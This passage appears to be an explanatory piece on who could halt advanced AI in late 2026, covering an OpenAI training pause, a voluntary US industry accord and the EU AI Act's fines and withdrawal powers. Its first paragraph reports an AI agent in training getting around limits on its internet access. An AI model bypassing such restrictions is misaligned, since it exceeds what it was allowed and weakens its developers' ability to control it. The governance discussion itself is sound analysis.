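In late 2026, companies could still stop their own AI when they wanted to. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and some other uses of its most capable models. OpenAI had the legal right, the technical ability and the money to do this. But the company itself chose to pause, and it would also choose when to resume.

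The US government mostly left such decisions to the companies. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI that covered internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a company that broke it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. The government could still pass a law or seize a data centre.

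The European Union went further. Since August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. The maximum fine on the leading companies' combined annual revenue of $120 billion would be $3.6 billion, less than the world was spending on AI chips and data centres every two days. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. This power is much stronger, but it would become harder to use as more European businesses came to depend on the model.
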